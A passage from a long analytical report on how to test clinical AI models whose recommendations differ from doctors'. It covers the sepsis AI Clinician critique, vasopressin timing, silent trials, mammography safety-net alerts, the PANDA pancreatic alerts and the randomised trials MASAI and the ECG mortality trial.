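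The sorting into states depends partly on chance, so the team built 500 versions and kept the one with the best worst-case score on Boston patients not used for training. On records from the 128 other hospitals, that version had a median score of 84.5 under weighted importance sampling, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time.

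The team also compared the doses patients received with the doses the model recommended. Mortality was lowest when the two matched, and it rose as the dose received moved further above or below the recommended dose.

Taken at face value, a score of 84.5 means that no more than about 8% of patients would die, roughly half of the 16.4% who died in hospital. That would be an extraordinary result from adjusting the doses of two treatments that every intensive care unit already uses, which is a reason to examine the method closely before believing the advice.

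### Criticism of the sepsis estimates

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, noticed an odd result in the AI Clinician paper. The AI Clinician team had also scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, and in most of the 500 versions it scored higher than the doctors' treatment, although nobody thinks that leaving septic patients untreated is better than treating them.

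Komorowski and colleagues (2019) explained the result in a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Only patients who received neither treatment count towards a no-treatment policy's score, and these patients are the healthiest. The reply argues that this bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do. The doctors' policy was closer to no treatment than the AI Clinician's, but scored lowest of the three.

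That is a fair answer to the charge that the AI Clinician scored well by withholding drugs. It doesn't address the wider complaint from Jeter and colleagues that differing from the doctors in hard cases protects a policy's score. If a very sick patient dies after receiving what the doctors thought best, the death lowers the doctors' score. It barely affects the score of a model that would have recommended something else, even if the patient would have died anyway. The reply accepts that little can be inferred where the two policies differ, whichever was right, but those are the cases in which the AI Clinician's advice would be novel.

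The team had tried to use every patient by softening the policy, so that it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and chose another treatment the other 1%. This keeps every weight above zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, a single disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the model therefore still contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

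The finding that mortality was lowest at matched doses has a different weakness, which is that policies with no clinical basis can produce a similar pattern. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, drew the same kind of graph for a similar sepsis policy they had derived from the Boston records, and mortality was again lowest where the doses matched. The curves had much the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

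This happens because doctors give high doses to patients who are likely to die. Most of the standard dose levels are small compared with those high doses, so nearly any policy will be close to what stable patients received and far from what the sickest received. The same effect could be present in the AI Clinician's results. Vasopressor doses matched its recommendations 58% of the time, but patients were on a vasopressor only 17% of the time. At least 41 of those 58 percentage points must therefore come from periods when the patient received no vasopressor and the model recommended practically none, and such patients tend to survive whatever the model recommends.

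Some of the team's other choices could also have affected the results. They left out patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. But the team identified these patients partly by whether they died soon after their vasopressors were stopped. Patients who survived after vasopressors were stopped stayed in the data, which could make stopping look safer than it was. The model also used some laboratory results that would not yet have reached the doctors at the bedside.

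Gottesman and colleagues also tested how stable such advice is. They sorted patients into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The later policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% when the process used 200 states. A surprising recommendation from one of these policies could therefore have been different if the software had started from another random number.

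Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their model recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because they used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones. The reply points out that one case from a different model shows little about the original.

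In their reply, the AI Clinician's developers called it a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend drug doses directly and needed prospective testing first. Later simulations gave its advice to doctors, but they tested how doctors respond to the advice, not whether it is right.

### The vasopressin rule

The OVISS study was about a narrower question, when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The overlap should be better because there are only two options at each hour. Kalimouttou and colleagues set aside 628 patients from the Californian hospitals, then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Each patient's record covered up to 120 hours.

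The rule's early start for vasopressin is close to accepted practice. A review, *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, gives the current guideline threshold as a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, only a little above the rule's median. Doctors also have some experience with early use, because an earlier trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16. The rule's recommendation to give the drug to most patients is further from what doctors usually do.

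The rule scored 31 points more than the doctors under weighted importance sampling, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. Among the 628 Californian patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which is compatible with a large loss or a large gain. The score is hard to interpret because it mixes deaths with other measurements. Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards can add up over many hours. For example, twenty reductions in the norepinephrine dose could offset a death in the score.

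Kalimouttou and colleagues checked hour by hour whether doctors had done what the rule recommended, and adjusted for the recorded differences between patients. Following the recommendation was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91) and much lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47).

Agreement in this analysis includes hours when both the rule and the doctors waited, so the figure does not isolate the novel advice to start early. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also gave it at some point, but only 338 of them received it in the hour the rule recommended. The result was similar when the researchers looked only at patients for whom the rule recommended the drug, which is somewhat reassuring.

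Confounding is the larger worry. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues add prompt antibiotics to the list. A team that starts vasopressin early may be more attentive in general, a possibility the OVISS paper raises. Its patients might do better for reasons unrelated to vasopressin.

The researchers calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that such a hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by a ratio of 1.46. Applying the same formula to the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result no longer statistically significant. Competent care that the records don't capture could plausibly have an effect of that size.

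They also ran two comparisons in which they expected no effect. First, they tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and found no clear link. This test could hardly have detected the confounding that matters, because neither a patient's illness nor a doctor's attentiveness should affect whether a death falls in an odd hour. Second, they replaced the learned rule with a fixed one, starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. Following the fixed rule was not linked to lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10), which is evidence against the idea that any early start would have looked beneficial.

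The main result was sensitive to details of the analysis. When the researchers gave somewhat less importance to distant outcomes, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer significant. The result also lost significance when they used two-hour periods and when they weighted all parts of the score equally. When they added hospital characteristics for the largest group of patients, the ratio was 0.87, with an interval that just included no effect.

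Murray and colleagues think the apparent benefit is larger than earlier trials would suggest. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials did not test the learned rule's timing for starting vasopressin, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from better timing. Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules used for comparison. One of them started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, well above the level at which guidelines already suggest adding it. A fairer comparison would use a rule that starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25.

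These results make earlier vasopressin worth testing, but they are too fragile to justify following the rule when a doctor has a reason not to. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings. The randomised trial in Utah and Idaho compares fixed thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, so it will not test the rule.

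### When the score contains the confounding

A high E-value can give false reassurance. Rhee's stroke study, a preprint by a single researcher at a medical software company, used a Korean registry and scored policies mainly by patients' disability after three months. One learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0101 points, a tiny but highly statistically significant gain. Its E-value was 18.37, which would usually be taken to mean that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could explain the gain.

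But disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment and scored the policy only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant. The confounding had come through the scoring, and an E-value does not detect confounding from that source.

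The correction may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a true effect, but the gain fell by 75%, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The finding comes from one registry and needs repeating elsewhere. It suggests checking whether any learned treatment policy keeps its advantage once having healthier patients no longer raises its score.

### Limiting a model to treatments the data support

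Rare treatments are especially likely to mislead a model that searches for the best result. Suppose eleven treatments have a true death rate of 40%, and doctors have used one in thousands of patients and the other ten in only five patients each. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten will have no more than one death among its five patients, and a model that ranks treatments by recorded death rate will place it above the familiar treatment. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a similar danger for severely ill patients. Common treatments have consistently poor results in these patients, while rarer ones may have favorable but unreliable estimates. Gottesman and colleagues saw policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, apparently for this reason.

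The usual remedy is to bar the model from recommending treatments that too few doctors have given. The AI Clinician excluded any change of state that appeared in the records fewer than five times after a given treatment. In 237 of its 750 states, 5% or fewer of the doctors' decisions matched its recommendation.

Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, make the limit explicit. Their system estimates the probability $b(a\mid s)$ that a clinician would choose treatment $a$ for a patient in condition $s$, and allows the treatment only if

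$$b(a\mid s)>\tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ ensures more recorded outcomes for each treatment the model may recommend, but it rules out more novel treatments. Among 1,000 similar patients, a treatment that only just passes a 5% threshold has about 50 recorded outcomes. If ten of those patients died, the 95% interval for the death rate would run from about 11% to 33%. At a 1% threshold, there might be ten patients and two deaths, and the interval would run from about 6% to 51%. At a 50% threshold, the model could recommend only the treatment that most doctors already choose.

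Any threshold above zero is meant to rule out unprecedented choices. It may still be possible to find which existing choices work best for which patients. Gottesman and colleagues think this is the right goal, since records cannot show the merits of a treatment that nobody tried. It could still be valuable where practice varies as much as it does in septic shock.

A threshold does not correct for confounding, however. If only one doctor in twenty chooses a treatment for a certain kind of patient, the doctors who do may have seen something that isn't in the records. Rarer choices are more likely to have been made for a special reason.

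How a system decides which patients are similar also matters. Qin and colleagues tested theirs on 587 people with ovarian cancer, who had received 2,552 treatments in 47 combinations. Two standard regimens made up 59% of the treatments, leaving an average of about 23 records for each other combination. If these were further divided by age, stage and general health, many combinations would have almost no direct support, so the system's estimate of what clinicians would choose must rely on patients who are only loosely alike. The formula for choosing treatments while the system learns in use also picks the best of all treatments, without applying a threshold.

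On the ovarian cancer data, the system's policy scored 33.26, compared with 14.06 for the best rival. But the team scored the policies in a simulation of patients that it had built from the same kind of records. If the simulation had learned a confounded pattern, a policy that exploited the pattern would score well.

Rhee's study is a harder test of restricted policies because two of its five families of algorithms were designed to avoid treatments with little support in the data. Neither showed a reliable gain over the doctors. The doctors may already have been choosing well among the treatments they used, or any real improvement may have required choices too rare for these methods to recommend. The registry data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

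## Prospective studies that follow the model's findings without randomisation

Prospective studies can collect the independent opinions and test results that past records lack. Researchers can record clinicians' opinions of new patients before running the model, then test the people it flags.

### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, a model runs on live patient data while its output stays hidden from the people treating those patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also call this a silent evaluation or a shadow trial. They regard the lack of local evidence on models' performance and safety as a major gap in knowledge. Alex John London, one of the co-authors, defended opaque models on condition that developers test them carefully.

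The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers freeze the model, including the threshold at which it raises an alert. If they later change either, they start a new count.
2. They connect the model to the hospital's live data, so that it receives only the information available at that moment.
3. They store each output, with the time, where clinicians cannot see it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* specifies that the output should not enter the medical record.
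4. Clinicians treat the patients as usual, and researchers record their diagnoses and decisions.
5. Researchers compare the model's output with those decisions and with what later happened to the patients.

Hiding the model's output from doctors prevents it from changing the outcomes its predictions are compared with. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents the predicted event, the alert will look like a false alarm. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describe research showing that a successful model can appear to get worse for this reason.

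Testing on live data also reveals faults that testing on old records misses. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of developers who chose their test patients using facts that emerged only after the prediction. They might have excluded everyone who moved to another hospital the next day, but that information isn't available when a live model makes its prediction.

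Nobody acts on the model's diagnosis in a silent trial, so the trial can show whether the diagnosis was right but not whether acting on it would have helped. It shows less about treatments, because doctors still choose what each patient receives, and so confounding and poor overlap remain. Researchers can ask doctors for their reasons on the day, which would supply some of the information missing from ordinary records. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early result linked to the outcome that matters.

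### What silent trials have found

Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Doctors did not see the predictions during the trial. The model's AUROC had been 0.90 in development but was 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the balance between left and right among the blocked kidneys, and the image format had all changed since development. After the team corrected for these differences, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further groups of patients.

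Other silent trials have found smaller problems or none. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography model was run on 9,266 cases at 12 sites without affecting care. The model needed a new threshold because the data differed from those used earlier. At the usual detection rate of about 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women, that many cases would include only about 70 cancers, which is enough to notice a shift in the model's scores but too few to judge its surprising flags. El Arab and colleagues also describe a study in which Schinkel and colleagues monitored a blood-culture model with its output hidden and found that its performance held up.

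Silent trials are easiest when every patient's outcome becomes known. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions. The model predicted how long each child would stay, so researchers could check each prediction once the child went home, whereas a missed cancer may take years to discover.

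El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of any kind that met their criteria for evaluating clinical AI after development. Few of these were silent trials. They cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that terminology and reporting varied widely and that there was no formal guidance. Researchers therefore have no agreed minimum trial length or number of disagreements. By the rule of three, even 50 disagreements without a serious error would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on the rate of serious errors in such cases.

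### When a hidden alert may be right

Suppose a model flags a patient's pancreas during a silent trial and the radiologist reports nothing unusual. The researchers may have information that could save the patient's life, but they are not allowed to share it under the trial protocol.

The main argument for withholding a model's alerts from clinicians is that nobody knows yet whether the alerts are useful. Acting on the first kidney model's predictions could have led to needless tests for some infants and false reassurance for others. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would have had without it. But the main argument weakens as more alerts are confirmed. If finding a cancer is worth nine unnecessary MRI scans, withholding alerts becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that more than one in ten is correct.

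In the interview study *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, doctors discussed models that can detect a risk unrelated to the patient's complaint from a heart tracing. A patient who came in with chest pain may not have agreed to screening for future disease, which raises questions about the doctor's duty to disclose and the patient's right not to know. The interviews were not about silent trials, where the problem is greater because patients may not know that a model is running at all.

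With no formal guidance to follow, each trial needs its own rule for when someone may see and act on the model's hidden flags, written before the first patient arrives. The rule should depend on how fast the disease moves. For a slow disease, a clinician outside the treating team could read the flags every week, after the treating doctor has recorded a diagnosis, and arrange tests where they seem worthwhile. The delay would do the patient little harm. Researchers could still compare the model's findings with the doctor's independent opinion, and they would gain the test results that past records lack.

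A weekly review would be too slow for sepsis. The rule might instead allow a monitor to telephone the ward when the model's alert and other signs both indicate immediate danger. Each call changes the patient's care, so researchers would have to log it and report those patients separately. Excluding them would remove some of the sickest patients from the results.

There is less reason to show clinicians the model's output during a silent study when the model recommends a novel treatment, because no quick test can show that the recommendation is right. A monitor might still step in over an error that any doctor would recognise, such as a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to.

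According to the orthopaedic guide, silent studies in the United States typically qualify for faster ethics review. That seems reasonable for a study that mainly checks whether a model works on live data. If the model looks for deadly diseases, the ethics board should also ask who will read the hidden alerts, and when.

### Judging the disagreements

Many disagreements remain unresolved at the end of a trial because no test can settle them. Researchers then use adjudication, in which reviewers judge each case without knowing which answer came from the model.

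Abou Mrad and colleagues wrote their advice for AI systems that grade clinical notes, but much of it applies here. Reviewers should work separately at first, and researchers should keep the original ratings and settle in advance how they will resolve differences. They also need to decide which differences count as errors and which are defensible. These steps matter because experts often disagree. In an audit that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist judged it.

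Novel advice is especially hard to adjudicate because expert panels are generally weak at judging novel findings, and because reviewers may guess that the more unusual answer came from the model, which would break the blinding. Adjudication works best for oversights, which doctors readily accept once someone points them out.

### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used adjudication to compare a model with doctors at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat run by software from K Health. The software combines the answers with the patient's medical record and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then sees the patient by video.

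The study was retrospective, but the software had made its recommendations before each doctor decided, so the comparison resembles a silent trial. The main difference is that doctors could read the recommendations by scrolling down the screen, and nobody knows how many did.

The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024. The researchers chose symptoms on which the software had already proved accurate. They left out 133 visits in which the software had withheld its recommendations because the need for emergency care was uncertain, so the results don't cover some of the hardest cases. A visit counted as an agreement only if the diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all matched. This happened in 262 visits (57%).

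Four experienced doctors then reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements, with at least two reviewers for each case. The researchers gave the sampled agreements extra weight so that the results represented all 461 visits.

| Reviewers' rating | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| AI recommendation better | 20.8% |
| Doctor's decision better | 11.3% |
| Equal | 67.9% |

When the ratings differed, reviewers favoured the AI about 65% of the time. They rated 2.8% of its recommendations as potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' decisions.

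The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI because the two sets had different formats. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. The reviewers may not have been biased, but even a slight bias could account for some of the AI's advantage. Rewriting both sets in the same format would have made blinding possible.

The disagreements were also hard to judge. A third reviewer joined whenever the first two gave scores more than one level apart on the four-level scale, which happened in 114 of the 199 disagreements but only two of the 85 agreements. The final scores matched fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76), but the reviewers gave them after discussing the contested cases.

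Most of the AI's advantage came from urinary symptoms, where reviewers rated it better in 41% of visits and the doctor better in 9%. For all other symptoms combined, the figures were about 16% and 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that relied on the overall result might therefore expect too much of the software for other symptoms, such as a cough.

Most of the better advice was not novel. When the AI scored higher, it was usually because a doctor had skipped a useful test, departed from guidelines or failed to refer a patient. For example, some doctors did not order a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Competent clinicians would have proposed the same steps, so the study supports using the software to catch oversights but provides little evidence about advice that would surprise a good doctor.

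After weighting, the doctor's decision was also potentially harmful in about eight of the 13 visits in which the AI's recommendation was potentially harmful. The researchers could have missed many of these shared errors if they had not reviewed some visits in which the AI and the doctor agreed. They did not follow the patients afterwards, so nobody knows whether those who received the lower-rated care did worse.

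### Diagnostic agents that talk to patients

K Health's chat is a structured interview, whereas newer diagnostic agents built on language models can hold an open-ended conversation. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one that has talked with patients before their primary care visits.

Such agents are difficult to test silently because the patient has to talk to them. A question about night sweats may remind a patient to mention them to the doctor, so if the doctor and the agent reach the same diagnosis, the doctor's opinion is not fully independent. Patients may also tell the doctor something different. At Cedars-Sinai, some told the doctor about a recent covid-19 infection or described their breathlessness differently, and the software's advice was worse as a result.

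In a fair test, researchers would save the agent's conclusion before the doctor joins and record what the patient told each of them. Comparing the agent's conclusions with clinicians', as the company Doctronic did for 500 cases, is a useful start. But for a novel diagnosis, researchers would also need a diagnostic test or later follow-up, because the doctor's conclusion is itself in dispute.

### Alerts after a normal mammogram

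Unlike a silent trial, the German PRAIM study acted on the model's unexpected findings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between 2021 and 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

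At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as normal and had a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. The radiologist first judged without the software's help whether a scan looked suspicious. If she called it normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert then marked the suspicious area, and she could accept or reject the alert.

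| Stage | Examinations | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Alert shown after a normal reading | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 24% |
| Breast cancer confirmed | 204 | 9% |

This is unusually direct evidence about cases where the AI and radiologists disagree. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Unexpected alerts that radiologists accepted were more reliable than ordinary suspicions. Among women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

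Eisemann and colleagues may overstate slightly when they say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The alert appeared when one radiologist read the scan as normal, and in some cases the second radiologist might have flagged the scan anyway.

The accepted alerts were also the less surprising ones, since a radiologist could see the problem once the software had marked it. The radiologist rejected the other 1,156 alerts even after a second look. These are closer to novel findings, but the study did not test them. Women also had no further tests if the consensus conference dismissed an accepted alert. Verification is therefore partial again, but the researchers know which alerts to follow up, and they plan to check after two to three years whether the women with rejected alerts developed cancer.

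The comparison with women screened without AI is less reliable than the count of 204 because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the team had to change its planned analysis. The unadjusted cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. After adjustment for the radiologists and the model's predictions, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%. The adjustment also turned a higher recall rate in the AI group into a slightly lower one.

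The team chose its method by simulation, and several checks gave similar results, so the adjusted figures may well be right. Still, they depend on the team having measured everything that influenced the radiologists' choices. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided that problem by using random assignment.

The developer also updated the software ten times during the study and changed the underlying AI models three times. The 204 cancers therefore reflect the performance of several versions, not just the latest one.

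### PANDA's alerts in Chinese hospitals

PANDA looks for a much rarer cancer, so more of its alerts are false. Cao and colleagues found that its sensitivity for the most common pancreatic cancer was 34.1% higher than the radiologists' average, which suggests that it can detect cancers many radiologists would miss. In their hospital tests on 20,530 consecutive patients, it detected 92.9% of known pancreatic lesions, with a specificity of 99.9%.

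Routine use at the Ningbo hospital that Wang described for the *New York Times* tests this promise. The table shows the hospital's approximate figures alongside those from PRAIM.

| | PRAIM safety net | PANDA in Ningbo |
|---|---|---|
| People or scans examined | 260,739 women | More than 180,000 scans |
| Alerts | 2,233 | About 1,400 |
| Alerts that doctors thought worth pursuing | 1,077 (48%) | About 300 (21%) |
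| Cancers found | 204 | About two dozen |
| Cancers per 100 alerts | 9 | Fewer than 2 |

PRAIM's 2,233 alerts were all for scans that a radiologist had just read as normal, whereas Ningbo's 1,400 may include alerts for lesions that doctors already knew about. The Ningbo figures therefore don't show how often PANDA was right when it contradicted a doctor. A hospital could measure this by having radiologists write their reports before they see the alert, as in PRAIM.

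Doctors did not follow up on about 1,100 of the Ningbo alerts. They may have had good reasons, such as an old scan that explained the abnormality. But if even one in 100 of those patients had an early cancer, PANDA correctly flagged another 11 cancers, almost half the number the hospital found. Follow-up can also fail because patients don't attend. Nearly all the patients Cao and colleagues invited for an MRI scan stayed away.

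If 300 patients have a further scan and about 24 of them have cancer, doctors scan about 12 people for each cancer they find. That seems worthwhile for such a deadly disease. It would seem much less worthwhile if all 1,400 patients needed an invasive test, because that would mean nearly 60 procedures for each cancer.

### Overdiagnosis and the patients nobody flagged

One reason a confirmed finding may not help the patient is overdiagnosis, which means detecting a real disease that would never have caused trouble. In breast screening, the main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts and do not always become invasive.

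DCIS made up 30% (61 of 204) of the cancers found through PRAIM's safety net, compared with 17% of cancers in the group screened without AI. After adjustment, the AI group had one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was DCIS and 0.4 was invasive, with an interval of −0.2 to 1.0 for invasive cancer. The most aggressive grade of invasive cancer was less common in the AI group. The extra cancers found with the model thus tended to be those least likely to kill. Eisemann and colleagues note that some of the DCIS might have become invasive before the next screening. If so, fewer women in the AI group should develop cancer in the following years, but it will take time to find out.

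Survival after diagnosis can also mislead. A patient who will die of pancreatic cancer in December whatever doctors do survives five months if symptoms lead to a diagnosis in July, but eleven if a model finds the cancer in January. Cao and colleagues note that early detection of pancreatic cancer is associated with longer survival, but part of that association could arise in this way. To find out whether earlier detection saves lives, researchers have to compare deaths among everyone offered the model with deaths in a similar group not offered it.

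Following up only the patients a model flags also leaves out any cases it missed. In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI software found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans it had tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Those using their old software found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose which software to use for each scan, so the software may not have caused the difference. But radiologists using the AI software typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, against 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert, and some may have looked less carefully because of the tag.

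Long follow-up can supply some of the missing information, as the Google mammography study shows. Before the silent trial, the researchers ran the model on 115,973 old mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The model had flagged 25% of the interval cancers, those found between screenings. Its overall sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first radiologist. Both figures look low, probably because the long follow-up revealed cancers that a shorter study would not have counted.

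For rarer diseases, testing a random sample of unflagged patients is impractical. If 13 adults in 100,000 have pancreatic cancer, MRI scans of 10,000 people whom PANDA had not flagged would find, on average, about one missed cancer at most. Linking every scan to a cancer registry for several years would be far cheaper and would also show what happened to patients whose alerts doctors had dismissed.

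## Randomised trials of the model and of its disagreements

Random assignment removes the main weakness of PRAIM, whose radiologists chose when to use the AI software. If chance decides which patients' doctors see a model's output, the two groups should differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody recorded. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference in outcomes chance is likely to produce, and any larger difference is probably due to the model.

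### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients gives the most statistical power for a given number of patients, but the same doctor may then treat patients in both groups. A doctor who often gets reminders from the model to check for heart failure may start checking patients in the group without reminders too, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

Randomising clinicians keeps each clinician in one group, although colleagues still talk to each other. It also requires more patients, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar outcomes. The planners of a Kenyan trial of a language-model assistant allowed for this by counting 9,000 visits as about 6,000 independent ones.

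Randomising whole hospitals separates the groups best but leaves few hospitals to compare. The vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho has only 13, which is one reason to switch each hospital between the two policies and compare its results under each.

### MASAI and the cancers found between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

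The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if the trial ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which it narrowly did.

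The trial is good evidence that the software can replace much of the second reading without missing many more cancers. The software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

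Radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 in the control group. They found about 74 extra cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some may never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel may be right, but a better test would be whether radiologists find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group at later screenings.

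The same caution applies to the trial's sensitivity figures. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if none of the extra cancers mattered clinically.

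The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found that false positives were equally common in both groups, at 1.5%. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's equipment, so the results may differ with other equipment.

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening. The extra cancers found suggest that the software's marks sometimes helped radiologists notice cancers they would have missed. But the difference between the groups is the number of cancers found because of the marks minus any missed because only one radiologist read the scan. It does not show how often the software was right when a radiologist disagreed with it.

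### An alert about the risk of death

Few trials of medical AI have been designed to test whether it reduces deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports one that was. The team trained a neural network to analyse an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimate the patient's risk of dying. They randomised 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. In the intervention group, doctors received the network's report and a warning if the risk was high.

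Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (interval 0.70 to 0.99). The researchers also ran the network on the control patients' tracings, so they could compare high-risk patients whose doctors received a warning with those whose doctors did not. Among these high-risk patients, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.90), or about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients according to Topol in *When medical AI is lifesaving*.

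Those are striking results for a warning that named neither a disease nor a treatment. High-risk patients whose doctors received the warning got more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues say they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about a third of the overall reduction of seven deaths per 100. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as cancer or infection. The upper end of the main interval is also very close to 1, and several of the researchers may profit if other hospitals buy the technology. Another group should repeat the trial before hospitals rely on the size of the effect.

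Lin, one of the trial's leaders, told the American Heart Association that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors would have given intensive care to the obviously ill anyway (*Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, 2023). If so, the benefit came mainly from cases where the alert contradicted the doctor's impression. The trial cannot confirm this directly, because the doctors did not record their own estimates of each patient's risk before seeing the alert.

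### More diagnoses but no fewer deaths

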